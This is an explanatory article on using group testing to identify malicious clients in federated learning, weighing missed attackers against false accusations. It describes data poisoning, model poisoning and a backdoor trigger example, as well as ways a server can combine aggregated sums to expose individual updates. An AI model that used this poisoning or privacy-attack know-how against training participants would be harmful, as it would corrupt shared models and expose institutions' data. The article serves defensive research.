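# Group testing for locating malicious participants in distributed training, and the balance between detection and false accusation

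## Why groups of participants are tested instead of individuals

Group testing is a method for finding the few defective members of a large population by running tests on groups instead of on each member alone. It began in wartime medicine, and researchers have since applied it to distributed machine learning, where many parties train one model together and a few of them may send corrupt contributions. The organiser forms groups, checks the combined contribution of each group, and infers who is responsible from which groups look suspicious. The organiser can still miss a culprit or blame a party that did nothing wrong.

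A participant is any party that contributes to training. A participant whose contribution is corrupt is called malicious, or an attacker, even if the cause is a broken machine. All other participants are benign.

### A round of federated learning

Most of this research concerns federated learning, a form of distributed training in which every participant, or client, keeps its own data. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

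1. The organiser's server selects clients that are free to take part. A phone, for instance, may qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data and computes an update: a long list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model, that gives the change its data call for.
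4. The server combines the updates, usually into an average, which may give more weight to clients with more data.
5. The server applies the average to the shared model, and the next round begins.

In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically 2 to 100 of them. The server can identify each client and include it in every round. Cross-device federated learning runs on phones and other devices, in populations of up to ten billion. Each round uses perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices, and 5% or more of these drop out before the round ends. The server has no identifier for selecting a particular device again, and each device will probably take part only once.

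Identifying a malicious participant is therefore most useful in the cross-silo setting. An organiser can exclude a named hospital from all later rounds, whereas a phone would probably not have come back anyway. A single client can also do more harm in this setting. Avent and colleagues point out that an adversary with one client may be insignificant among millions of devices but have an enormous effect on a small consortium.

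### How a participant corrupts the model

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data and then runs the training program as instructed. For example, a client can plant a backdoor by adding a small visual mark to its pictures of green cars and labeling those pictures "bird". The finished model will work normally on almost everything, but anyone can get a picture of a green car classified as a bird by adding the mark. A cruder attack just gives training examples the wrong labels, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as label flipping.

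In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update itself. Suppose a model has one parameter and ten clients of equal weight. Nine clients compute an update of +1, and the tenth sends −19. The average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so one client has reversed the direction of training. That client could have produced any other average, because plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update.

Data poisoning also produces a corrupt update, so checking updates can in principle catch both. In *FedGT*, the main study of group testing in federated learning, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) focus on data that someone corrupts before training starts. They consider this the realistic threat among established institutions, since an outsider is unlikely to gain control of a bank's or hospital's machines during training. Corruption can also have innocent causes, such as the hardware faults, miscalibrated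 imaging equipment and errors in label mapping that Malkani (2026) lists in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*. A hospital that numbers its diagnoses in the wrong order may send the same update as one that swaps the labels on purpose, in which case inspecting the update cannot distinguish them.

### Why the server does not look at single updates

Inspecting each update to find malicious participants can compromise privacy, because a server that holds an update can sometimes reconstruct part of the data used to compute it. Xhemrishi and colleagues cite such model-inversion attacks as the reason for hiding updates. Membership inference, in which an attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training data, can also do harm. NIST gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where a patient's presence in the data already has privacy implications.

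Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates and no single update. A common version works with masks that cancel. Let hospitals A, B and C have updates 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, 35 for B and C. In every pair one hospital adds the number and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74
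- B sends 7 − 50 + 35 = −8
- C sends 1 − 20 − 35 = −54

The server adds these up and gets 12, which is 4 + 7 + 1. Real protocols mask every parameter and draw the masks from the whole range of possible values, so the server learns nothing from a single masked number. They also need a way to handle clients that drop out partway through a round, because those clients' masks would otherwise stay in the sum.

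Now let B send an update of −300 instead of 7. The sum is now −295. Anyone who expected a small positive number can see that something is wrong, but the masks that protect B's patients also hide who sent the bad update. *SecureFed* (2025) describes this as a privacy guarantee that can unintentionally conceal malicious activity. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) ran a protocol with 10, 40 and 70 simulated institutions. It hides individual updates from the server, but they claim no protection against poisoning or malicious clients. Robust averaging rules limit the effect of bad updates without identifying who sent them. However, according to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), secure aggregation was built mainly for sums, and its compatibility with these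 rules remains an open question.

Xhemrishi and colleagues run secure aggregation inside each group, so the server obtains the group aggregate, which is the sum or average of the members' updates. Groups of one client give ordinary federated learning, where the server sees each client's update, while a single group of all n clients gives full secure aggregation, where the server cannot identify attackers. Group sizes in between give up some privacy for some ability to identify attackers.

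A group test is a yes-or-no check on a group aggregate. A positive result means that the organiser suspects an attacker in the group. A group that does contain an attacker is called contaminated, even if it tests negative, and a group without one may still test positive.

### Dorfman's pooled blood samples

Group testing goes back to *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943). The US Public Health Service and the Selective Service System were screening draftees for syphilis, using one laboratory analysis per man. Dorfman proposed testing in two stages. The laboratory first mixes blood from, say, five men and analyses the mixture. If the mixture is negative, all five are clear after a single analysis. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately, using blood kept back from his original sample.

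How much this saves depends on the group size k and on the prevalence p, the share of the population that is infected. If infections are independent, all k men in a group are healthy with probability (1−p)^k, and the mixture is positive with probability 1 − (1−p)^k. Each man accounts for 1/k of the pooled analysis and, if the pool is positive, for one further analysis of his own. The expected number of tests per person is therefore

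1/k + 1 − (1−p)^k.

At p = 5% and k = 5 this is 0.2 + 1 − 0.774, or about 0.43. For 100 men, the laboratory runs 20 pooled analyses, of which between four and five are positive on average, and then retests about 23 men, for a total of 43 analyses instead of 100. Five is also the best group size at that prevalence. Dorfman tabulated the best sizes for other prevalences. At 1%, groups of 11 reduce the work to 20 analyses per 100 men. At 15%, groups of three reduce it only to 72, and at 30% even the best group size requires 99.

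He considered the method worthwhile only when prevalence is low and observing a group is easier or cheaper than observing its members one by one. Federated learning meets the second condition because privacy requirements permit observing a group but not its individual members, even though checking a single update may take little computation.

The same privacy rule removes Dorfman's second stage. In the example, the laboratory retests about 23 men, of whom only five are infected on average, and the retest clears the other 17 or 18. A server that may not open individual updates cannot retest participants individually, so the organiser must clear the benign members of a positive group another way, for instance by placing each participant in several overlapping groups.

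Dorfman could also treat his blood test as practically free of error. He explicitly set mistakes aside and noted that syphilis tests reacted even to very dilute samples. Tests on averaged updates are less reliable, because averaging dilutes a corrupt update and benign updates differ from one another. An example near the end of his paper, in which every batch of a chemical is impure to some degree, is a closer parallel. Mixing n batches averages their impurities, so one batch at the permitted limit, mixed with pure ones, raises the mixture to only 1/n of that limit. An inspector who retests every mixture above this threshold will miss no bad batch, but will often find nothing wrong. Raising the threshold avoids such retests but lets some bad batches pass. Dorfman wrote that no simple general solution to this problem had been found.

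### Counting the two errors

A missed attacker is a malicious participant whom the organiser does not flag. A false accusation is a benign participant whom the organiser flags as malicious. Suppose that 100 participants include 10 attackers, a prevalence of 10%, and that some procedure ends with 17 accusations:

| | Accused | Not accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign | 9 | 81 | 90 |
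| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of attackers the procedure catches, here 8/10 = 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign participants it accuses, here 9/90 = 10%. Precision is the share of accusations that are correct, here 8/17, or about 47%; the other 53% are false. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80), or about 0.59.

With a false-positive rate of 10%, more than half of the accused are innocent, because there are nine times as many benign participants as attackers. The share of false accusations grows as attackers become rarer. With 10 attackers among 1,000 participants and the same 80% recall and 10% false-positive rate, the organiser accuses 8 attackers and 99 benign participants, so 93% of the accusations are false. Anyone deciding whether to act on an accusation needs to know this share, and calculating it requires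 the prevalence of attackers as well as the false-positive rate.

This is why published figures need to be read with care. Xhemrishi and colleagues divide both kinds of error by the total number of clients. In the table above, that gives 0.09 for false accusations and 0.02 for missed attackers, although a fifth of the attackers were missed. Accuracy, the share of all participants classified correctly, is even more misleading. It is 89% in the example, but would be 90% if the organiser accused nobody.

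*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) describes a method that removes clients by giving them almost no weight in the average. The paper puts recall and accuracy first and calls precision less critical when most clients are benign. In one of its harder tests, with 10% malicious clients, recall was 0.7 and accuracy 0.940. Per hundred clients, that means three missed attackers and ten accusations, three of them false. Losing three of ninety benign clients may matter little if the only concern is the quality of the shared model. But it matters to the clients who are excluded, and in a small consortium false accusations also hurt the model.

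### What a false accusation costs

Malkani measured how losing data affects accuracy by training on real hospital datasets with one honest hospital left out. One dataset contains skin images from six centres, the largest of which holds 53.4% of the training images. Under plain, unweighted averaging, leaving that centre out lowered accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. When the centre stayed in and attacked, accuracy fell by a further 8.5 points on average. Expelling it would therefore raise accuracy by 8.5 points if it were malicious but lower it by 10.6 if it were honest. Leaving out two of the five smaller centres lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. On heart-disease data from four hospitals, leaving out one of the two largest lowered accuracy by 8.2 or 12.8 points under plain averaging, and by 15.0 to 19.1 under several robust rules. The loss clearly depends on which hospital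 is missing, although these were simple linear classifiers and larger models may react differently.

The excluded hospital also no longer benefits from the other hospitals' data. In Malkani's worst cases, staying out of the federation lowered a hospital's accuracy on its own patients by 34.4 points in the heart data and 42.0 points in the skin data.

False accusations also fall unevenly across participants. A defence that looks for unusual updates tends to flag participants with unusual data. In Malkani's heart data that was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 30 training patients; in the skin data it was often the largest centre. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) tests a defence that accepts or rejects each client's update. Over six experiments, the defence rejected 13.5% of all benign updates, but 69.2% of those from five of the data partitions. Those five supplied only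 6.5% of the benign updates but accounted for a third of the wrongful rejections. A defence with an acceptable average error rate can therefore still reject a few honest participants most of the time.

Removing a participant can also damage its reputation. In a consortium of six hospitals, everyone will know which one was removed, and "malicious" suggests intent when the evidence may only be an odd-looking update. Removing a phone doesn't carry this risk, but its owner may end up with a keyboard model that has learned little from people who write as they do.

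## How participants are assigned to groups

Without Dorfman's second stage, an organiser whose groups don't overlap can only accuse every member of a positive group or none of them. If the groups overlap, each participant can belong to a different combination of groups, so the pattern of positive results can point to a single participant.

### A grid of nine clients

An assignment matrix records who belongs to which group. It has a row for each group and a column for each participant, with a 1 where the participant is a member and a 0 elsewhere. Suppose that nine clients stand in a square, with clients 1, 2 and 3 at the top, 4, 5 and 6 in the middle, and 7, 8 and 9 at the bottom. The three rows and three columns of the square are the groups:

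| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left column | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle column | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right column | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each client belongs to a different pair of the six groups, so a lone attacker contaminates a pair that no other client would. This requires more communication, because every client takes part in two secure aggregations instead of one.

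### Adaptive and fixed designs

The grid is a fixed design, meaning the organiser chooses all the groups beforehand and can test them at the same time. In an adaptive design, such as Dorfman's two-stage scheme, later groups depend on earlier results. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) describes binary splitting, an adaptive method that needs fewer tests. To find one attacker among 16 participants, the organiser tests all 16 together and then eight of them. If the second test is positive, the attacker is among those eight; otherwise, the attacker is among the other eight. Three more halvings identify the attacker, for a total of five tests. For k attackers among n participants, a refined version needs about k log₂(n/k) tests, plus a number proportional to k.

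No method can do much better, because T yes-or-no results can form only 2^T patterns, and each possible set of attackers must produce a different one. There are 455 possible sets of three attackers among 15 clients, but eight tests can produce only 256 patterns. Eight tests therefore cannot always identify all three attackers, however the organiser chooses the groups.

Adaptive testing is hard to combine with secure aggregation. Binary splitting ends by testing one participant alone, which privacy rules forbid, and an organiser who stops earlier has only narrowed the search to a small group. Avoiding direct tests of the smallest groups does not ensure privacy either, because a server that knows the sum for eight clients and the sum for four of them can subtract to get the sum for the other four. With a fixed design, the organiser can check for such leaks before any client sends an update.

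### Disjunct matrices

Fixed designs need more groups than adaptive ones, at least if the organiser wants certainty. Certainty comes from using a d-disjunct assignment matrix, in which, for every choice of d participants, each remaining participant belongs to at least one group that contains none of the d. If there are at most d attackers and the tests make no errors, every benign participant belongs to at least one negative group and no attacker belongs to one. The organiser can then accuse everyone who appears only in positive groups without making a false accusation.

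The grid is 1-disjunct but not 2-disjunct. Client 2 shares the top row with client 1 and the middle column with client 5. If clients 1 and 5 are the attackers, both of client 2's groups contain an attacker, so no negative group clears client 2.

Swapping the roles of cells and lines gives a layout that can handle two attackers. Each of the square's nine cells is now a group, and each client is a line of three cells, so it belongs to three groups. The lines are the three rows, three columns and six diagonals, including diagonals that leave the square on one side and re-enter on the other. This gives 12 clients in nine groups, with four clients per group. Two lines share at most one cell, so two attackers can be in at most two of an honest client's three groups. At least one of its groups therefore has no attacker, which shows that the client is honest. This layout is the smallest interesting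 case of the affine plane, a geometric construction that Shangguan and Ge (2015) use in *New bounds on the number of tests for disjunct matrices* to show how few groups can be enough.

For large numbers, according to results by D'yachkov and others that Shangguan and Ge cite, the smallest d-disjunct matrix for n participants has at least

d² log n / (2 log d)

groups, and at most about 3.7 times as many. The number of groups thus grows slowly with the number of participants but almost with the square of the number of attackers.

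Group testing can save nothing in a small consortium, because the number of groups needed grows with the square of the number of attackers, d. Shangguan and Ge prove that a d-disjunct matrix with fewer groups than participants must have at least 0.864d² groups. For up to five attackers, earlier results they cite put the minimum for such a matrix at (d+1)², which is 9 groups for two attackers, 16 for three and 25 for four. With only 15 clients, identifying three attackers with certainty therefore takes 15 groups, as many as testing every client alone.

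Many of these extra tests become unnecessary if the organiser accepts a small chance of error. Aldridge and colleagues report that fixed designs with randomly chosen groups then need about as few tests as adaptive ones, as long as the number of attackers grows no faster than about n^0.41. But that result is for very large populations and error-free tests, so it doesn't cover fifteen hospitals with noisy tests.

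### SAFELearning's random groups

An early system for federated learning kept its groups disjoint and relied on chance and secrecy instead of overlap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SAFELearning*, wanted to stop backdoors in a population of about a thousand clients. Their attackers control the updates they send. To outweigh the benign clients in the average, each attacker has to magnify its update by a factor that grows with the number of clients per attacker. A group with more attackers than the others should therefore have a conspicuously large sum. Each round runs as follows:

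1. The server and each client contribute random numbers, committing to them before revealing them. A hash function turns these into a random identity for the client, and the order of the identities decides who joins which group. The groups are the leaves of a tree, and the server has to settle the tree's shape before it learns the identities. Neither the server nor a client can steer anyone into a chosen group.
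2. Each client hides its update under two kinds of mask. One kind cancels when the server adds up the client's own group. The other cancels only when the server combines groups higher up the tree, and until then it protects the group's sum.
3. The masks between groups leave the leading binary digits of each parameter uncovered. The server can read these digits in every group's sum, and a magnified update is likely to show up there.
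4. The server measures how far each group's visible digits lie from those of the current global model, and calculates the standard deviation of these distances. If it exceeds a threshold, the server replaces the most distant group's sum with the current global model and calculates again, until the spread is small enough. The threshold is a multiple of the average standard deviation over recent rounds.

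The server keeps group assignments secret because colluding attackers who knew their groups could adjust how much they magnified their updates until all the group sums looked alike. However, clients need one another's public keys to agree on masks, and two attackers who received the same neighbour's key would know that they shared a group. The server therefore alters each key with a fresh random number before passing it on, and each client shares masks with only a few neighbours.

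The leading digits reveal some information about the clients, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they reveal no more than the global model does. They compare two upper bounds on the probability that a client's update lies far from the disclosed value, and show that the bounds agree on average for a suitable choice of digits. However, the amount of leakage could still differ, because the argument only compares upper bounds.

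In the experiments, 1,000 simulated clients trained an image classifier in 27 groups of about 37. In most scenarios where attackers were active only in the last round or the last five rounds, the server detected every attack and dropped nearly all the groups containing attackers and no others. When five attackers were active from the start, the server missed them in the first few rounds, when benign updates vary most, but the model later lost the backdoor. When there were more attackers than groups, the server replaced most of the groups and training stalled.

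The zero false-positive rate in these results covers only groups that contain no attacker, so it omits the benign members of contaminated groups. If five attackers were in five different groups, about 180 benign clients would have their contributions to that round discarded, and the rate would still be zero. The system doesn't identify individual attackers, so all clients, including the attackers, return in new groups in the next round. A population of a thousand can tolerate these losses, but a consortium of 15 would lose a large part of its data with every group it dropped and still not know which member to investigate.

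### Groups from error-correcting codes

Xhemrishi and colleagues regard SAFELearning as the closest approach to their own, FedGT. They let the groups overlap because they wanted to identify the attackers. Their assignment matrices come from error-correcting codes, which add check digits to a message so that the receiver can find and repair garbled digits. A code's parity-check matrix has a row for each check, listing the digits whose sum must be even. In FedGT, each digit corresponds to a client, each check to a group, and each garbled digit to an attacker.

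For 15 clients they use a BCH code, a standard type of error-correcting code, which yields eight groups of four. One matrix that fits this description is easy to write down. Group 1 contains clients 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each further group moves every number up by one:

| Group | Clients | Group | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 5 | 5, 6, 8, 12 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 9 | 6 | 6, 7, 9, 13 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6, 10 | 7 | 7, 8, 10, 14 |
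| 4 | 4, 5, 7, 11 | 8 | 8, 9, 11, 15 |

For 30 clients, Xhemrishi and colleagues use another code, which forms 12 groups of six. Clients belong to 2.1 groups on average in the smaller layout and 2.4 in the larger one, so a round of group tests requires somewhat more than twice as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation.

A good error-correcting code does not always make a good group test. Two garbled digits in the same parity check cancel because their sum is even, whereas two attackers in the same group still contaminate it. The BCH code can therefore repair any two garbled digits, but the group test built from it cannot always identify two attackers. In the layout above, groups 1, 5, 7 and 8 are contaminated whether the attackers are clients 1 and 8 or clients 8 and 12. The layout is also uneven, since client 8 belongs to four groups and client 1 to only one.

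Aldridge and colleagues' bound, which comes from counting the possible patterns of test results, limits what any layout of this size can achieve. With eight error-free tests and three attackers placed at random among 15 clients, the chance of naming exactly the right three is at most 256/455, or 56%. With five attackers, it is at most 8.5%. With 12 groups and six attackers among 30 clients, it is below 1%. An organiser who uses these layouts should therefore expect some false accusations or missed attackers even if the tests are perfect, although most of the list of accused clients may still be right.

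Xhemrishi and colleagues choose a matrix by searching published tables of codes. The organiser specifies the number of clients, the privacy they require and an acceptable risk that every group is contaminated, and the search returns the matrix that allows for the most attackers within these limits. They suggest fixing the matrix in advance and showing it to the clients for transparency, whereas SAFELearning keeps its groups secret. Sharing the matrix is reasonable under their assumption that the data was corrupted before training began, but an attacker who can still adjust its updates might exploit a known layout.

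### Privacy as a limit on the design

Even if every group has four members, the server may be able to combine group sums to learn the sum of fewer than four updates. For example, if one group consists of hospitals A, B and C and another of B and C, subtracting the second sum from the first gives A's update. With more groups, the leak can be harder to spot because the server can multiply, add and subtract any of the sums it holds.

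Xhemrishi and colleagues have a proposition that covers all such combinations. The privacy of the design is r, the smallest number of clients whose updates remain in any combination of the group sums that doesn't cancel out completely. They equate this with secure aggregation among r clients.

For the grid, r is three. A combination gives each of the six groups a weight, and the coefficient of a client's update is the sum of its row's and column's weights. Suppose only one or two clients remained, meaning that only their coefficients were nonzero. At least one row would then have no remaining client, so its weight would cancel each column's weight, and the three columns would have equal weights. The clients in any row would therefore have the same coefficient, so either all three would remain or none would. This rules out one or two remaining clients, but three are possible because a combination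 that uses only one group leaves that group's three clients.

The 12-client layout that handles two attackers does worse, although its groups are larger. Suppose the sums of the three groups in the middle row of cells are subtracted from the sums of the three in the top row. Each of the nine column and diagonal clients belongs to one group in each row, so their updates cancel. The bottom-row client belongs to none of these six groups. The result is three times the difference between the top-row client's update and the middle-row client's, so r is only two.

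Xhemrishi and colleagues calculate r from the binary code that the rows of the assignment matrix generate. In a binary code 1 + 1 = 0, but the server adds real numbers, so the results can differ. For example, three hospitals could be assigned to the groups {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. In binary arithmetic, every combination of these rows involves two hospitals or none, which suggests a privacy of two. With real numbers, (A + B) + (A + C) − (B + C) = 2A, which exposes A's update. The binary calculation fails because the three rows add up to zero modulo 2, even though none of the three real sums is redundant.

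The binary number is safe if the rows are independent modulo 2, meaning that no selection of them adds up to zero. Suppose the server can combine the real sums so that only w clients remain.

- The matrix contains only zeros and ones, so there is also a combination with fractions as weights that leaves some of these w clients and nobody else. Multiplying by a common denominator turns the weights into whole numbers, and halving them as long as all are even makes at least one of them odd.
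- Now replace each odd weight by 1 and each even weight by 0, and add modulo 2. At least one row stays in the combination, so independence ensures that the result is not zero.
- A client whose update had cancelled before still has a coefficient of zero, because zero is even. The binary combination therefore involves at most w clients.

Any leak in real arithmetic thus has a binary counterpart that involves no more clients, so the binary minimum never overstates the privacy. Both FedGT matrices meet the condition, because they have as many rows as their codes have check digits. The binary minimum is four for the 15-client matrix and six for the 30-client one. Since single groups have these sizes, the real minimums are also four and six. The grid's six rows are not independent, since each client appears in two of them, but the right column's sum follows from the other five sums and can be left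 out. The remaining five rows are independent modulo 2, and the binary minimum is again three.

The proposition counts only the group sums, but the server may see other sums of the same updates. After the group tests, FedGT excludes the accused clients and runs another secure aggregation over the rest. Suppose the organiser of the grid accuses client 5, and the other eight clients then aggregate the updates they have already computed. The three row sums add up to the total for all nine clients, so subtracting the new sum from that total gives client 5's update. A falsely accused hospital would lose the protection of secure aggregation as well as its place in the training. To avoid exposing the update, the organiser can treat the later sum as another row of the matrix, or have the remaining clients train again before they aggregate.

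### Sums from many rounds

Repeated training gives the server more sums to combine. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, recovered single updates from ordinary secure aggregation, in which each round yields one sum over a random selection of clients. They write the server's observations as

G = P × U,

where each row of G is the sum from one round, U contains each client's update, and P has a 1 wherever a client took part in a round. P is in effect an assignment matrix with rounds in place of groups, except that the server in their scenario doesn't know it.

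If each client's update stays the same from round to round, the client's column of P must be a combination of the columns of G. The server searches for columns of zeros and ones that satisfy this condition. Usually too many do, so Lam and colleagues narrow the search using statistics that federated systems collect, such as the number of times a phone trained in rounds 1 to 5. Once the server has P, it can solve for U.

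The method recovered P without error for up to 1,024 clients, given enough rounds, in tests with artificial updates, 10% of clients in each round and a participation count for every ten rounds. It needed more rounds when participation was higher or the counts were coarser. Lam and colleagues also tested it on updates from a real image classifier, with 100 clients and 200 rounds. These updates varied somewhat from round to round. The method still recovered P completely in most settings, but it recovered only 6% in the worst one.

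In the main tests, the server kept the model fixed so that each client's updates stayed nearly the same from round to round. A server that follows the rules changes the model every round, so the attack must treat the resulting changes in the updates as noise.

Another experiment tested how well an image could be reconstructed from a client's update when the update came from that image alone. The quality score, where higher means a closer match, was 36.5 for one client's update, 18.8 for the sum of two, 13.9 for four and 6.1 for 32. One image per client is an easy target, but the figures suggest that a privacy of four offers real protection, although much less than aggregation over a large group.

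In group testing, the server doesn't need to reconstruct the matrix, because the organiser designed it. Suppose the server uses the rows and columns of the nine-client grid in one round and the six diagonals in the next, while the updates stay the same. Each layout alone has a privacy of three, but over the two rounds every client shares a group with every other client exactly once. The server can add the four sums that include client 1 and subtract the total for all nine clients, which leaves three times client 1's update.

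Lam and colleagues suggest adding noise to the updates, blurring the participation counts, or no longer collecting those counts. Only noise in the updates would help against a server that already knows the groups. An organiser who wants to repeat the tests can also keep the same groups in every round, so that the server gains no new combinations of updates if the updates haven't changed.

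## How a group's combined update is tested

For each group aggregate, the server has to arrive at a yes or a no.

### What the server can measure

To test an aggregate, the server can apply the group's average update to the current model and run the result on a validation set, a small collection of examples whose correct labels it knows. An attack that damages the model in general lowers its accuracy. An attack on a single class may barely change accuracy, so the server can also compute each class's recall, the share of that class's examples that the model classifies correctly. If clients have relabelled melanomas as moles, recall falls for melanoma but hardly falls for other classes. Neither measure will reveal a backdoor like the one involving the marked green cars unless the validation set contains pictures with the mark.

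*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies a performance test to groups of three. If a group's update lowers the shared model's performance by more than a set tolerance, all three members get a bad mark for that round. Smaller changes in either direction count as normal fluctuation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that honest members can mask an attacker, so that a group containing one causes no significant drop.

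The server can also compare aggregates as lists of numbers, without validation data. SAFELearning, for example, measures each group's distance from the current global model. Another option is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points differs most. An aggregate's position along that direction, called its first principal component, reduces thousands of parameters to one number. Xhemrishi and colleagues observed that groups with the same number of attackers tend to have similar first components.

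Such comparisons can separate the groups into clusters, but they don't show which cluster is free of malicious clients. Trusting the larger cluster would be unsafe, because in the 15-client layout above, client 8 alone can contaminate half the groups. FedGT therefore combines the first principal component with a measure of performance.

### FedGT's clustering test

Suppose that clients 8 and 12 are the attackers in that layout. Groups 1, 7 and 8 then contain one attacker each, group 5 contains both, and groups 2, 3, 4 and 6 are clean. The test works as follows:

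1. The server computes two numbers for each group. One is the utility of its aggregate on the validation set: accuracy if the attack is untargeted, or recall for the attacked class if it is targeted. If some classes are much rarer than others, the average of all the class recalls, known as balanced accuracy, replaces plain accuracy. The other number is the first principal component, which the server calculates from the weights of the layer that produces the class scores. For a targeted attack it uses only the weights that feed the attacked class.
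2. Each group is now a point in a plane. The server runs k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k clusters and keeps each point close to the centre of its own. It tries every k from 1 to 5, because a group of four can contain anything from zero to four attackers.
3. The Silhouette score helps the server decide whether there is more than one cluster at all. For a given point, let a be the average squared distance to the other points in its cluster, and b the average squared distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b). With a = 1 and b = 10 it is 0.9; a point equally far from both clusters scores 0, as does a point alone in its cluster. The server averages the scores over all groups. If no k gives an average of at least 0.6, it treats all the groups as a single cluster.
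4. Otherwise the server picks the k with the highest Dunn index. This is the smallest squared distance between two cluster centres, divided by the largest squared distance between two points in the same cluster. It is high when clusters are compact and far apart. In the example, the best k should be three.
5. The groups in the cluster with the highest average utility test negative. All others test positive.

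If every test is correct, groups 2, 3, 4 and 6 test negative and groups 1, 5, 7 and 8 test positive. Xhemrishi and colleagues use two indices because the Dunn index, which works better when clusters contain few points, compares clusters with one another and so cannot indicate that there is only one.

Group 5 should form a cluster of its own, which suggests that it contains more attackers than groups 1, 7 and 8, but the final step labels all four simply as positive. If the attackers were instead clients 1 and 8, the same four groups would be positive, but group 1 would contain two attackers and group 5 only one. A test that reported the number of attackers could distinguish the two cases. Graded results have a precedent in virus screening, where Nambiar, Pan and colleagues (2024) sorted pooled samples into three levels instead of two (*Semi-quantitative group testing for efficient and accurate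 qPCR screening of pathogens*). At an infection rate of 2%, their two-stage scheme needed 24% fewer tests than Dorfman's.

### How often the test is wrong

Xhemrishi and colleagues measured the share of group tests that gave the wrong result, using 15 clients and a validation set of 100 examples. In the targeted attacks, malicious clients relabelled ones as sevens in MNIST (handwritten digits), horses as deer in CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and melanomas as moles in ISIC2019 (skin images). In the untargeted attack, they moved every label up by one.

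| Dataset | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.41% (26 of 480) | 2.29% (11 of 480) |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.16% (22 of 240) | 4.58% (11 of 240) |
| ISIC2019 | 19.53% (25 of 128) | 3.91% (5 of 128) |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the number of runs, with eight group tests in each. The ISIC2019 figures come from only 16 runs per attack, all with the same division of data among clients. In those runs, an average of 1.6 of the eight test results were wrong under the targeted attack. The percentages also combine false positives, which put benign clients under suspicion, with false negatives, which help to clear an attacker.

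Targeted attacks are probably harder to detect because few validation examples test for them. A random sample of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures contains about ten horses, so misclassifying one more horse lowers recall for horses by about ten percentage points but overall accuracy by only one. Some of the chance variation in recall cancels out when groups are compared, because the server tests every group's aggregate on the same pictures.

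Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute the high error rate on ISIC2019 to heterogeneous data. Some benign clients have such unusual images that they harm the model, and the test flags their groups. Removing these clients can improve the model, but the organiser has still falsely accused them. Heterogeneity cannot be the whole explanation, because the same clients with the same images produced an error rate of only 3.91% under the untargeted attack. Two of the 15 clients have very unusual data, and a model trained on such data may favour certain labels. If recall for melanoma is the only measure, a benign client whose model rarely predicts melanoma looks much like one that has relabelled its melanomas. Averaging over all classes makes this confusion less likely, and the untargeted attack also does more damage, which makes it easier to detect.

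Error rates could be higher in practice, because these experiments measured recall for the class under attack, which an organiser would first have to identify. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest monitoring the recall of every class in every group, but with ten classes, a group with no malicious participants could look bad by chance on any one of them.

The organiser also has to choose the Silhouette cutoff. Xhemrishi and colleagues describe FedGT as needing no tuning, but they used a cutoff of 0.6 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and zero for ISIC2019 because of its heterogeneity. With a cutoff of zero, the server relies on the Dunn index alone and almost always finds at least two clusters. At least one group then tests positive even if there are no attackers.

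### How averaging dilutes an attack

Suppose the server measures one number on each aggregate, such as its projection onto a fixed direction. Benign updates vary independently around a common mean with standard deviation σ. An attacker's update varies in the same way, but the attack shifts it by Δ. If the server could see individual updates, an attacker's update would be, on average, Δ/σ standard deviations from the benign mean.

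In the average of k updates, one attacker's shift shrinks to Δ/k. The random variation shrinks as well, but more slowly. The variances of k independent updates add up to kσ², and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves σ²/k. The standard deviation of the average is therefore σ/√k, and the signal, measured in standard deviations, is

(Δ/k) / (σ/√k) = Δ/(σ√k).

Using the sum instead of the average doesn't help. The shift is then Δ and the standard deviation is σ√k, so their ratio is the same.

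An attacker whose signal would be 4 if the server could see its update alone would have a signal of 2 in a group of four and 1 in a group of 16. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for clean groups wrongly flags 5% of them. A contaminated group exceeds this threshold with probability Φ(signal − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The probability of detecting the attacker is therefore about 99% for the single update, 64% in a group of four and 26% in a group of 16. In a group of six, the size FedGT uses for 30 clients, it is just under 50%.

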